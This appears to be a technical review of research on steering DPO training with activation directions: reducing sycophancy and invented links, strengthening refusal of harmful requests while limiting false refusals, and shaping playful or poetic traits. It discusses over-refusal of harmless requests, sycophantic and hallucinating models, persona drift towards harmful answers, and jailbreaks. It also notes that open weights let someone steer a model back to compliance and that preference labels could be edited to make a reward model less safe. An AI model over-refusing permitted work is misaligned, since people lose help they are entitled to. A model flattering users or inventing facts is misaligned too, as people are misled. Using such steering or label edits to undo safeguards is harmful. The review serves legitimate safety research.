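The audit of Dolci by prompt type identified four narrower behaviours, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove each from Llama-3.1-8B. They tested every model on 100 prompts per behaviour. The physics and fan-fiction scores again run from 1 to 7, and a program checked whether each link led to a working page. The table shows the best result for each behaviour.

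| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | Best intervention | Result | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising users who ask about dubious physics | 1.32 | 2.18 | Reward shaping | 1.80 | 44% |
| Writing questionable fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | Keyword filter | 3.83 | 7% |
| Naming the benchmark behind a description | 8% | 25% | Reward shaping | 23% | 12% |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | 37 links | 412 links | Filter for links | 354 links | 15% |

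All four behaviours decreased, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and even that result is fragile. A difference of 58 would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if each link were an independent event, but links tend to come several to a response, so the true probability is probably higher. The filter was also the best of five interventions on the same prompts, and choosing the best after seeing the scores makes its effect look larger than it is.

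The fall from 25 to 23 percent on the benchmark is a difference of two prompts and could be due to chance. One version of reward shaping added five points to the margin of the targeted pairs, which reduced their initial effect on training to about 1 percent of normal, almost the same as deleting them. Yet deleting the targeted group of prompts resulted in a rate of 28 percent, higher than with no intervention. If the two methods acted on roughly the same pairs, the gap between 23 and 28 percent is probably noise.

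The preference pairs help explain why these behaviours are hard to isolate. One prompt describes a research idea and asks which dataset would suit it. The chosen response names COCO, a collection of labelled images, and explains why it fits, while the rejected response is just the word "coco". Rewarding the fuller answer therefore also rewards details about a benchmark. In another pair, a user complains that nobody has properly explained what a photon is. The chosen response first tells the user they're "absolutely right to be frustrated", then promises a physical explanation. The rejected one gives a definition and then praises its own accuracy. A policy could learn flattery from this pair, but it could also learn to address the user's confusion.

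The case of links resembles the bold text example. Removing every pair whose chosen response matched a regular expression for links cut 9,732 pairs, or 3.75 percent of Dolci, but the model trained on the rest still invented 354 links. Unless the filter missed many links, most of the increase came from pairs without links in the chosen response. Those pairs may have taught the model to give longer answers with lists of resources, which often contain links.

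For fan fiction, a keyword filter removed 0.1 percent of the data and a filter for the whole group of prompts removed 0.3 percent. The keyword filter had almost no effect, and the broader filter resulted in a score of 3.91, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO. The model had probably already learned the habit from the larger group of similar stories in the SFT data.

Physics praise is the most promising case because it fell as shaping became stronger, with scores of 2.17, 2.09, 2.09 and 1.80 at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The lowest score came at the strongest setting, so a higher strength might have reduced praise further. However, the score measures only praise. A model could stop complimenting the user and still treat the nonsense equations in the test prompts as meaningful, which is the more serious fault.

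### When the data contain little of the trait

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in general. They measured it with 15 tasks, including tests of whether a model abandons its answer when the user asks if it is sure and whether it reassures people who have behaved badly. DPO had barely changed the SFT model's already high score. As the strength of reward shaping increased, sycophancy returned to roughly its SFT level and stayed there, even at very high strengths that reduced accuracy on OLMES.

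Researchers have concluded that a trait is hard to change when the preference data contain too little of it. Reward shaping relies on the difference between the trait's scores in the chosen and rejected responses. If two responses are about equally sycophantic, most of the measured difference is error.

Suppose this error is typically 0.2. At a strength of 1, it shifts a pair's margin by 0.2, which hardly matters. At a strength of 16, the shift is 3.2, enough to lower the factor that scales the gradient from 0.5 to 0.04 for some pairs and raise it to 0.96 for others, regardless of what the model could learn from them. Some good examples then have almost no effect on training while others have too much, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

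Another possible explanation is that the sycophancy direction, which came from responses GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to write, may miss the subtler kinds of sycophancy that the 15 tasks measure. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by adding preference pairs in which a polite correction is preferred to an equally polite agreement with a false claim. If shaping with the same direction then reduced sycophancy below the SFT level, the shortage of data was the problem. The developer would also need to test the added pairs without shaping, since they might reduce sycophancy on their own.

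### What to ask for when someone reports a removal

The report should give the rate of the targeted trait and of every related trait before and after the intervention. For the formatting study, this would be a table with a row for each targeted habit and a column for each measured one. A selective method would produce large changes on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The report should also include the underlying rates alongside the recovery percentages, and separate rates for right and wrong answers if the trait varies with accuracy.

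An average score isn't enough to measure general ability. The OLMES score in these experiments is the mean of 17 tasks, including seven sets of mathematics problems from one source and seven sets of exam questions from another, so a loss of ten points on a single task would lower it by only 0.6 points. Removing headings and tables could also make a long answer harder to use, which OLMES wouldn't show. For the four prompt-specific behaviours, the published results include only the target measure, so readers can't tell whether the interventions made the model worse in other ways.

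Developers should test a method at several strengths to see where accuracy begins to suffer. A steady fall in the unwanted trait as strength increases is also better evidence than a single low score. They should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Training at least two models with different random seeds would show whether a change of two prompts in 100 is larger than the variation between runs.

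The final measurement should also be independent of the detector used in training. If the detector misses bold text in LaTeX, training won't remove it, and the detector will wrongly indicate that all bold text is gone. String search solved this problem for formatting, but flattery has no such simple test. The report should therefore include human ratings or a judge that had no part in training, and the report's reader should check some of the answers.

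### A proposal for related concepts

Bhalla and colleagues think interventions will need to account for how concepts relate to one another. Markdown formatting, for instance, is a broad concept that includes tables, horizontal rules and bold text. A developer might want to reduce all of it, or remove bold text and keep the rest. For sycophancy, a developer might want to reduce deference to false premises while preserving politeness and legitimate agreement.

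They suggest three approaches, all untested. The first combines SAE features into concepts at several levels of detail, so that a developer could act on every bold-text feature at once or on formatting as a whole. The second removes the broad concept from the narrow one. With unit-length directions $v_{\text{bold}}$ and $v_{\text{style}}$, one way to do this would be

$$v'_{\text{bold}} = v_{\text{bold}} - (v_{\text{bold}} \cdot v_{\text{style}})\, v_{\text{style}}$$

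If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the part that remains has a length of only 0.6. It would respond less to other formatting, but also less to bold text, so measurement errors would matter more.

The third approach models how concepts depend on one another. It fits the problem with accuracy and bold text most closely, because it could compare the use of bold text among equally accurate answers. Formatting would be a good first test for all three approaches, since a string search can count each formatting habit without relying on the detectors.

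## Strengthening refusal of harmful requests

Developers want a model to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, whereas they simply want less bold text or flattery. They therefore need to measure both the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, called the *false-refusal rate*. The hardest harmless requests to handle correctly are those that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

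Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and retraining raises the refusal rate on harmful requests to 92%. The retraining is a clear gain if the refusal rate on harmless requests rises only to 6%, but a poor trade for most products if it rises to 25%, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the retrained model refuses 12 more harmful ones in either case, but also 99 more harmless ones in the first case and 1,980 more in the second.

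A statistic from signal detection theory combines the two rates:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ is the share of harmless requests refused, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. More caution alone leaves $d'$ unchanged; it rises only if the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The original model has a $d'$ of 2.5, so if it only became more cautious, it would refuse about 14% of harmless requests by the time it refused 92% of harmful ones. If the model refuses only 6% of harmless requests at that point, $d'$ is 3.0, an improvement. If it refuses 25%, $d'$ is 2.1, and it distinguishes the two kinds of request less well than the original model did.

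### DPO made models refuse less of everything

Because Dolci contains many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, Bhalla and colleagues measured how DPO affects a model's safeguards and tried to strengthen them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B on Dolci, and the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 on its own mixture of 337,000 preference pairs. Their tests of harmful requests included HarmBench, which has both plain requests and jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safeguards). They also measured how often each model complied with the benign prompts in the WildJailbreak test.

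All four models gave harmful answers more often after DPO than after SFT, but they refused harmless requests less often. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 21.7 percent of harmful requests after DPO, up from 15.7 percent after SFT, and refused 1.2 percent of harmless requests, down from 11.2 percent.

If every harmful request that did not get a harmful answer is counted as refused, $d'$ rose from 2.2 to 3.0 for this model, from 2.4 to 3.2 for Olmo-3-7B and from 2.6 to 2.8 for Tulu 3. The 32-billion-parameter model refused no harmless requests after DPO, so its $d'$ has no finite value. The figures are rough because the two rates come from different tests, but they suggest that the models became less inclined to refuse in general, and not worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

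A combined score can hide this. The study's main safety score averages five benchmarks, four of which contain only harmful requests. A model that refused everything would therefore score at least 0.80, higher than the Llama model's 0.758 after DPO.

### The refusal direction and what it can change

All the interventions start from a *refusal direction*. For each model, Bhalla and colleagues computed this direction by taking the SFT model's activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracting the mean for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. As with the trait directions, a response's refusal score is the highest projection of any of its tokens onto this direction.

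The direction comes from prompts, so it may partly represent that a request is harmful, in which case a harmful answer could also get a high score. But adding the direction to the activations changes how often the models refuse, which is some evidence that it also captures refusal.

Bhalla and colleagues computed every score from the SFT model before DPO and stored the results. If the scores came from the model being trained, it might learn to change its activations, and therefore its scores, without changing what it writes.

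The first intervention, filtering, ranks the pairs by how far the rejected response's refusal score exceeds the chosen one's, and drops up to 5 percent of them, starting with the highest-ranked. These should mostly be pairs in which a compliant answer was chosen over a refusal.

Reward shaping keeps every pair and adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \lambda\,[\,\tilde s_w - \tilde s_l\,]\big)$$

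Here $\tilde s_w$ and $\tilde s_l$ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is negative to strengthen refusal. Suppose $\lambda$ is −2 and the two scores differ by one standard deviation. If the refusal is the chosen response, the expression inside $\sigma$ starts at −2, and the factor that scales the pair's gradient is 0.88. If the refusal is the rejected response, the expression inside $\sigma$ starts at +2 and the factor is 0.12. Pairs that favour refusal therefore start with about seven times the influence of pairs that reject it.

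This also explains how shaping, unlike filtering, can go beyond what the data teach. If refusal and compliance won equally often across many such pairs, ordinary DPO would learn no preference between them. With the added term, the average loss would be smallest when refusal's implicit reward is two points higher than compliance's. Even if compliance won 73 percent of these pairs, refusal's implicit reward would still be one point higher.

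### Results by model

The third intervention, steering, pushes activations along the refusal direction during training, on either the chosen or the rejected responses. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over several benchmarks. The second is the percentage of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model did not comply with. Lower is better for both. The table shows the setting that Bhalla and colleagues reported as best for each intervention.

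| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 / 11.2 | 12.0 / 10.4 | 9.0 / 10.0 | 7.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 1.2 | 13.2 / 2.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 19.7 / 2.4 |
| DPO with filtering | 15.6 / 4.0 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 5.1 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 6.0 |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0 / 15.6 | 1.4 / 19.6 | 3.4 / 3.6 | 0.3 / 14.4 |
| DPO with steering on chosen responses | 5.9 / 18.0 | 9.4 / 8.4 | 11.6 / 0.4 | 17.9 / 1.6 |
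| DPO with steering on rejected responses | not listed | not listed | not listed | 8.8 / 1.2 |

Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful answers on every model, and accuracy on OLMES stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO's. Bhalla and colleagues call it the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, this holds only for the 32-billion-parameter model. The other three models refused more harmless requests after shaping than after SFT, and far more than after ordinary DPO.

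Filtering looks better when false refusals are counted as well as harmful answers. It lowered both rates relative to SFT on all four models, though the share of harmful answers barely moved on the Llama model. On that model, filtering gave 15.6 percent harmful answers and 4.0 percent false refusals, while shaping gave 4.0 percent harmful answers and 15.6 percent false refusals. The two methods have the same $d'$ there (2.8) and about the same $d'$ on Olmo-3-7B (3.1) and Olmo-3.1-32B (3.6). On these three models, then, shaping seems to have made the model more cautious than filtering did, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On Tulu 3, shaping had a higher $d'$ than filtering (3.8 versus 3.2).

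The added term may cause the false refusals, because it has no separate factor for whether the request is harmful. If refusing a harmless request scores high on the direction, the term rewards that refusal too. A developer could test this by applying the term only to pairs with harmful prompts.

The comparison has some weak points. On the two small models, the best settings were the strongest Bhalla and colleagues tried, a 5 percent filter and a $\lambda$ of −5, so a larger filter might have closed part of the gap. They ran only one setting of each method on the 32-billion-parameter model, with $\lambda$ at −2, so its low rate of false refusals may partly reflect weaker shaping. Model size alone can't explain the differences, because Tulu 3 also had different data. The compliance figures are all multiples of 0.4 percent, as they would be with 250 prompts, so a gap of two or three points could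 be noise.

Bhalla and colleagues also show how the result changes with the strength of shaping, which developers can adjust. They plot refusals of harmful requests against OLMES accuracy, but a plot against false refusals would be more useful for choosing a strength.

### Why steering worked better on rejected responses

The first version of steering pushed activations *away* from refusal while the policy processed a chosen response. It applied to at most 10 percent of pairs, those in which the chosen response's refusal score was highest relative to the rejected one's. This makes refusals harder to produce during training, so the model should learn a stronger tendency to refuse, which remains after steering is removed. The method greatly reduced harmful answers from the Llama model but had little effect on Tulu 3.

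To find out what had gone wrong, Bhalla and colleagues measured *dose-response curves*, which show how a model's refusal rate changes with the amount of the refusal direction added to its activations. They ran each trained model on 200 held-out prompts and used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals. The curves are normally S-shaped, but after training with steering on chosen responses, pushing a model towards compliance had less effect than usual.

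Training might have only rotated the direction, so that the old one no longer matched it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore estimated a new direction from each trained model and repeated the test. The loss was smaller but did not disappear, so rotation can explain only part of it. Their explanation is that training encourages the model to counteract the intervention. The model has to write refusals while the intervention pushes it away from them, and it can do so by becoming less sensitive to that push.

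The second version applied steering to the rejected responses instead. In some pairs the rejected response is a refusal, so ordinary DPO would train the model to refuse less. Steering can account for this effect so that the weights don't have to learn it. On Tulu 3, the only model with a published figure, this version cut harmful answers from 19.7 to 8.8 percent, with false refusals at 1.2 percent, the lowest of any version of that model. Its $d'$ is 3.6, versus 2.8 for ordinary DPO. A developer who cares most about false refusals might well prefer it to shaping.

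Bhalla and colleagues write that they steered positively on the rejected response, which would normally mean towards refusal, but their results table gives a strength of −10. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the sign. The negative sign fits the argument better, because steering away from refusal makes the rejected refusal temporarily less likely, so the model appears to have already learned the pair. Steering towards refusal would give the model more to unlearn.

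Reward shaping avoids this difficulty because it acts on the loss without constraining how training reduces it. Neither reward shaping nor filtering noticeably weakened the refusal direction.

### Correcting a reward model's data

Two other teams corrected safety data with SAE features and trained reward models on the result. Movva and colleagues worked with LMArena, where voters penalise refusals. They found the pairs on which their refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A Llama-3.2-3B reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9 percent of the safety questions on RewardBench 2 right. Guessing would give 25 percent, so this model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Training on data with 1,000 pairs swapped raised accuracy to 46.2 percent.

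That is a gain of 37 percentage points, with no significant loss on the benchmark's other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions. The corrected model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The same votes also determine chatbot rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, the Elo ratings of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who selects models by such a ranking may therefore be rewarding compliance with harmful requests, even without training on the votes.

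Shi and colleagues removed pairs instead of reversing them. Of their 32 safety features, some are more active in chosen responses (the set $S^+$) and the others in rejected ones ($S^-$). Each pair receives the score

$$\frac{\Phi(h^+)}{|T^+|} - \frac{\Phi(h^-)}{|T^-|}, \qquad \Phi(h) = \sum_{m \in S^+} h_m - \sum_{n \in S^-} h_n$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the summed feature activations of the chosen and rejected responses, and $|T^+|$ and $|T^-|$ are their lengths in tokens. A low score suggests that the label favours the less safe response. Dropping the lowest 4 percent of the pairs raised the safety score on the original RewardBench from 92.30 to 94.20 for a 1-billion-parameter reward model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for a 3-billion one.

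Removing pairs at random never raised the two models' scores above 92.97 and 94.73, respectively, so the choice of pairs probably matters. Removing more than 4 percent of the pairs gave smaller gains. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger cuts also remove rare borderline cases that the model could learn from. But they report two different scores for the larger model after an 8 percent cut, 95.95 and 94.83, a difference more than half the size of the best gain.

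Edits of this kind can also make a reward model less safe while barely changing its chat scores, so developers should control who can alter preference labels.

Neither team trained a policy on the corrected data. Both report a single safety score, so a developer using either method would have to measure separately how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

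### Keeping false refusals down

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why the two rates tend to rise together. Training on harmful requests also increases the preference for refusal on harmless requests that resemble them. The paper's remedy, called GOAL, changes the gradients of those harmless lookalikes. If $g$ is such a gradient and the unit vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another and span the directions associated with refusal, the projection is

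$$g' = g - \sum_k (g \cdot u_k)\, u_k$$

The remaining gradient still reduces the loss on the harmless examples, to a first approximation, but no longer moves the weights along the refusal directions. The gradients from harmful requests stay unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less likely to refuse when it should.

The wording of the refusals matters too. For its safety pairs, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to decline. The human refusals had low probability under that model, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and caused the model to forget other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. This change takes little effort for anyone adding refusals to a preference dataset.

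DPO can leave safeguards intact. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, the preference pairs favoured refusals over compliance with harmful requests. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt, and false refusals fell to 11 percent. But judges rated 94 to 95 percent of the refusals as low quality, because DPO had given the models no incentive to write fluent Hausa. Developers working in a language the model knows less well should therefore read the refusals as well as measure how often the model refuses.

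With reinforcement learning, the balance between rewards can also shift during a run. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a set-up that rewards the model on harmful prompts for both harmful content in its reasoning and a safe final answer. The safety of the answers soon stopped improving, but the reward for harmful reasoning continued to drive training. The reasoning on harmless prompts then became more harmful too, and false refusals got worse. A developer who measured the rates of unsafe answers and false refusals at regular checkpoints could see when to stop training or change the reward weights.

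### Tests that are still missing

The harmful-answer rates in the main study come from fixed sets of prompts. Some are jailbreaks, but nobody adapted them to the retrained models. An attacker can try one wording after another until something works, so the 0.3 percent for Tulu 3 after shaping probably understates the risk. A fairer test would give attackers the same number of attempts against each version of a model and report how often they succeed.

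Shaping may protect a model that people can reach only through a company's service, but it gives much less protection once anyone can download the weights. The refusal direction still works normally after shaping, so someone with the weights could presumably steer the model back towards compliance.

The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the experiments changed only the DPO stage. Frontier models often also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or undo the effect. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments since June 2026, and the results table has no error bars to show how much the rates vary between training runs.

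A new team could start with Olmo-3-7B, drop 5, 10 and 15 percent of the pairs in separate runs, and apply several strengths of shaping in others. They could repeat each run with different random seeds. Plotting harmful answers against false refusals would show whether shaping can improve this model in ways that dropping more pairs can't.

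## Strengthening a chosen personality trait

A developer can count refusals, but playfulness comes in degrees, so increasing it first requires a way to measure how playful a response is. For this, Bhalla and colleagues used a *persona vector*, a difference-of-means direction for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) with traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used it to audit open models for 53 traits.

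### From an adjective to a score

The recipe starts from nothing but the name of the trait:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a one-sentence definition, a scoring rubric and five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for playful answers, the other for the opposite.
2. The SFT model answers 240 questions under each of the ten prompts. The 2,400 answers cover subjects from ethics to everyday advice.
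3. A second model, Qwen3-235B, discards refusals and scores the rest from 0 to 100. Answers to the playful prompts stay if they score at least 50, and answers to the opposite prompts stay if they score at most 50.
4. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two groups, with each answer's activations averaged over all its tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues took the vector at layer 24 and scaled it to length one. As with refusal, a response's score is the highest projection of any of its tokens. The recipe for the vector averages over whole answers, but the score depends on a single token, so one exclamation could give a dull answer a high score. Longer answers also have more chances to contain a high-scoring token. Comparing the scores with average projections would show how much this matters.

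According to *VSPO* (2026), researchers have used persona vectors to monitor shifts in a model's personality and to intervene during or after training. Developers can also estimate how fine-tuning will affect a trait, because a shift in activations towards a vector can predict a change in behaviour.

### Steering against a trait during fine-tuning

In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the trait's vector to the model's activations during training on data that show the trait. The vector already makes the model express the trait, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. The developer removes the vector after training.

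Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Fine-tuning on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait's score from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. With the strongest steering, sycophancy reached only 28–76 percent, depending on the model, but hallucination still reached 70–95 percent.

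Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. Refusals changed far more. Steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 61 to 22 percent on Llama, and from 72 to 4 percent and 91 to 6 percent on the two Qwen models. But the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage.

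The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. On Llama, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on HarmBench (11.9 percent, up from 8.2) and slightly less often on another test. Each figure comes from one training run, so these small changes could be noise. The large changes are less likely to be noise, and they mean that a vector named after one trait can change refusals while general ability stays the same.

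### The persona a model already has

A new trait modifies the character a model already has. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped that character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, averaged the activations for each role, and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the roles differ. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's ordinary answers lay close to the extreme on the evaluator and consultant side.

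The *Assistant Axis* is the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average over the roles. Some of the axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, which have only learned to predict text, the models more often said they had a job such as therapist or consultant.

A model can move along the axis within a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position. Models further from the Assistant end also tended to give more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance doesn't fully predict harm, though, since the angel and demon personas are about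 equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If $\tau$ is 3 and the projection is 1, the formula adds $2v$; it adds nothing if the projection is above 3. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The layers and the cap were chosen after trying many settings, so the reduction on new prompts could be smaller.

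Lu and colleagues repeated the mapping with 240 traits instead of roles. Conscientious, methodical and calm are at the Assistant end, while flippant and mercurial are at the other. "Goofy" is among the traits least like Qwen's default. Playfulness may therefore point partly away from the Assistant, so strengthening it could weaken the rest of the persona. The cosine similarity between the playfulness and Assistant directions would give a first indication before any training.

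### Making a model more playful

Bhalla and colleagues applied reward shaping with the playful direction to all of Dolci's preference pairs. Expression of the trait rose with every increase in the weight, while the average over the 17 OLMES tasks fell from the 43.1 percent of ordinary DPO:

| Shaping weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average ability (points) | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −3.3 | −6.9 | −10.7 |

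Performance fell roughly linearly, by 0.3 to 0.45 points per unit of weight. Scores in mathematics and logic fell most. At a weight of 32, accuracy on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles dropped from 25.5 percent to almost zero.

The way shaping reweights the pairs probably explains much of this. Suppose one response in a pair scores half a unit higher on playfulness than the other. At a weight of 1, the factor that scales the pair's gradient starts at 0.62 if the more playful response is the chosen one and 0.38 if it is the rejected one. At a weight of 8, the two values are 0.98 and 0.02, so at the start of training the model learns almost nothing from a pair in which a dry, correct proof was chosen over a playful, wrong one.

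To choose a weight, a developer can decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable on the worst-affected task, double the weight from run to run, and keep the smallest weight that gives enough of the trait. Leaving mathematics and logic pairs unshaped might also reduce the drop, though nobody seems to have tried this with playfulness.

Weights don't carry over from the refusal experiment to the playfulness one, because the refusal scores were in standard deviations and the playfulness scores were raw projections. Bhalla and colleagues used negative weights to strengthen refusal, but their appendix on traits gives positive weights with what looks like the same formula, which would make the model less playful. Anyone reusing the code should check, on a few pairs, that shaping gives more influence to those whose chosen response is more playful.

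A higher learning rate also increased the loss of ability. At a weight of 4, the loss grew from 1.4 to 3.9 points when Bhalla and colleagues tripled the rate, and to 5.9 points when they raised it tenfold. A run without shaping at each rate would show how much of that loss comes from the shaping.

### What the judge can miss

For each of 100 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 compared five responses from the shaped model with five from the baseline and rated the difference in playfulness from 0 (none) to 4 (dramatic). The baseline is ordinary DPO in the main text, where it scores 0 by construction, but the SFT model in the appendix.

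Because the baseline is zero by construction, the results don't show how often the judge reports a shift when there is none. The judge could tell which responses came from the trained model, and its instructions described the models as spanning a wide range and told it to use the full scale. It might therefore report a shift even between two sets of responses from the same model. Including unlabeled same-model comparisons would measure this error.

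The rating measures how densely signs of the trait appear in a response. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a model shaped too strongly can score high even when its text is incoherent, so the judge also answers yes or no on whether the response is coherent. This check catches only severe failures, such as endless repetition. Neither measure assesses whether the jokes are good or whether the user wanted them.

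The prompts also invite playfulness. They consist of small talk, matters of opinion, role-play, absurd questions and everyday mishaps that are at worst about as serious as a dead houseplant. Responses to them can't show whether the model jokes with someone who has just lost a parent.

Relying on a single judge is a smaller worry. *PERSONA* (2026) used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to score responses steered towards various personality traits, and all three gave higher scores as the steering became stronger. A trend as steady as the one for playfulness is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, though the exact scores might.

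### Confining a poetic tone to creative writing

Some traits are welcome only in certain settings. Bhalla and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to identify which of Dolci's chosen responses were creative writing, and selected about 6,400 pairs of fiction, poetry, lyrics and screenplays, or 2.4 percent of the dataset. They trained on all of Dolci but shaped only these pairs, using a direction for "poetic".

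The resulting model gained 40 Elo points over ordinary DPO on a creative-writing benchmark, equivalent to winning about 56 percent of direct comparisons. Language models judged the comparisons, and the gain may simply reflect their bias toward imagery. Bhalla and colleagues describe the model's responses to other prompts as nearly identical to the baseline's. At every weight from 1 to 64, average ability stayed between 0.9 points below the baseline and 0.3 points above it.

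They take the contrast with the playful runs as evidence that restricting the shaping to creative writing protected general ability. But the playful runs also used a different trait and shaped about forty times as many pairs. Shaping 6,400 random pairs with the poetic direction would show whether the choice of creative writing matters or whether only the small number of pairs does.

The result is still encouraging compared with OpenAI's case, where references to goblins spread well beyond the personality for which they had been rewarded. One possible reason for the difference is that 97.6 percent of the pairs kept their ordinary training signal, and many of them would have discouraged poetry in an answer about tax or code.

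### Why this worked when reducing sycophancy did not

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, which vary widely in playfulness and, within creative writing, in poetic language, but little in sycophancy. The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, since 6,400 were enough for the poetic tone. The two responses in a pair also have to differ by more than the error in the score. A developer can check this before training by scoring a few hundred pairs with two independently built directions for the same trait and seeing whether the score differences agree.

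However, the experiments differed in other ways. Bhalla and colleagues tried to increase playfulness but to reduce sycophancy, which the SFT model already showed a lot of. They measured playfulness by its visible signs, whereas many of the sycophancy tests depend on what the model concludes. Word choice may be easier to change than judgment. Trying to reduce playfulness and increase sycophancy with the same data would help separate these explanations.

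### What a stronger trait brings with it

Strengthening a trait can cause unwanted behaviour even when the trait itself changes as planned. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model responses in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

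Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, except that one model's MMLU score dropped. Ability tests like those in the playful experiment could therefore miss this kind of harm. Two models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on colder versions of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the errors. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the preprint's 7.4-point average. Comparing these figures requires checking which conditions each one covers.

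The evidence on whether warmth training weakens refusals is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak. They reduced the problem by using training conversations in which less agreeable users receive warm, calming replies.

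Traits also spread between subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers about one subject and measured the trait in others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that show the trait, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion used for $d'$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of subjects. For sycophancy the two rates were nearly equal, so a model that flatters in 80 percent of its legal answers would do so in about 80 percent of its financial ones. Changing the learning rate or weight decay reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. Training only the last few layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but did nothing for sycophancy.

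These models trained only on examples that showed the trait, while the poetic model also trained on a lot of ordinary data. Including many ordinary examples from other settings is therefore a sensible precaution when trying to confine a trait, though nobody has yet compared the two designs directly.

The playful and poetic evaluations covered single replies, but the drift Lu and colleagues observed develops over many turns. *Open Character Training* (2025), which used synthetic data to train 11 personas into three open models, reports that these personas were more robust than those created by prompting or steering. A good test for a playful model would be a conversation that moves from small talk to a bereavement or a medical question, with jokes, factual errors and refusals counted at each turn.
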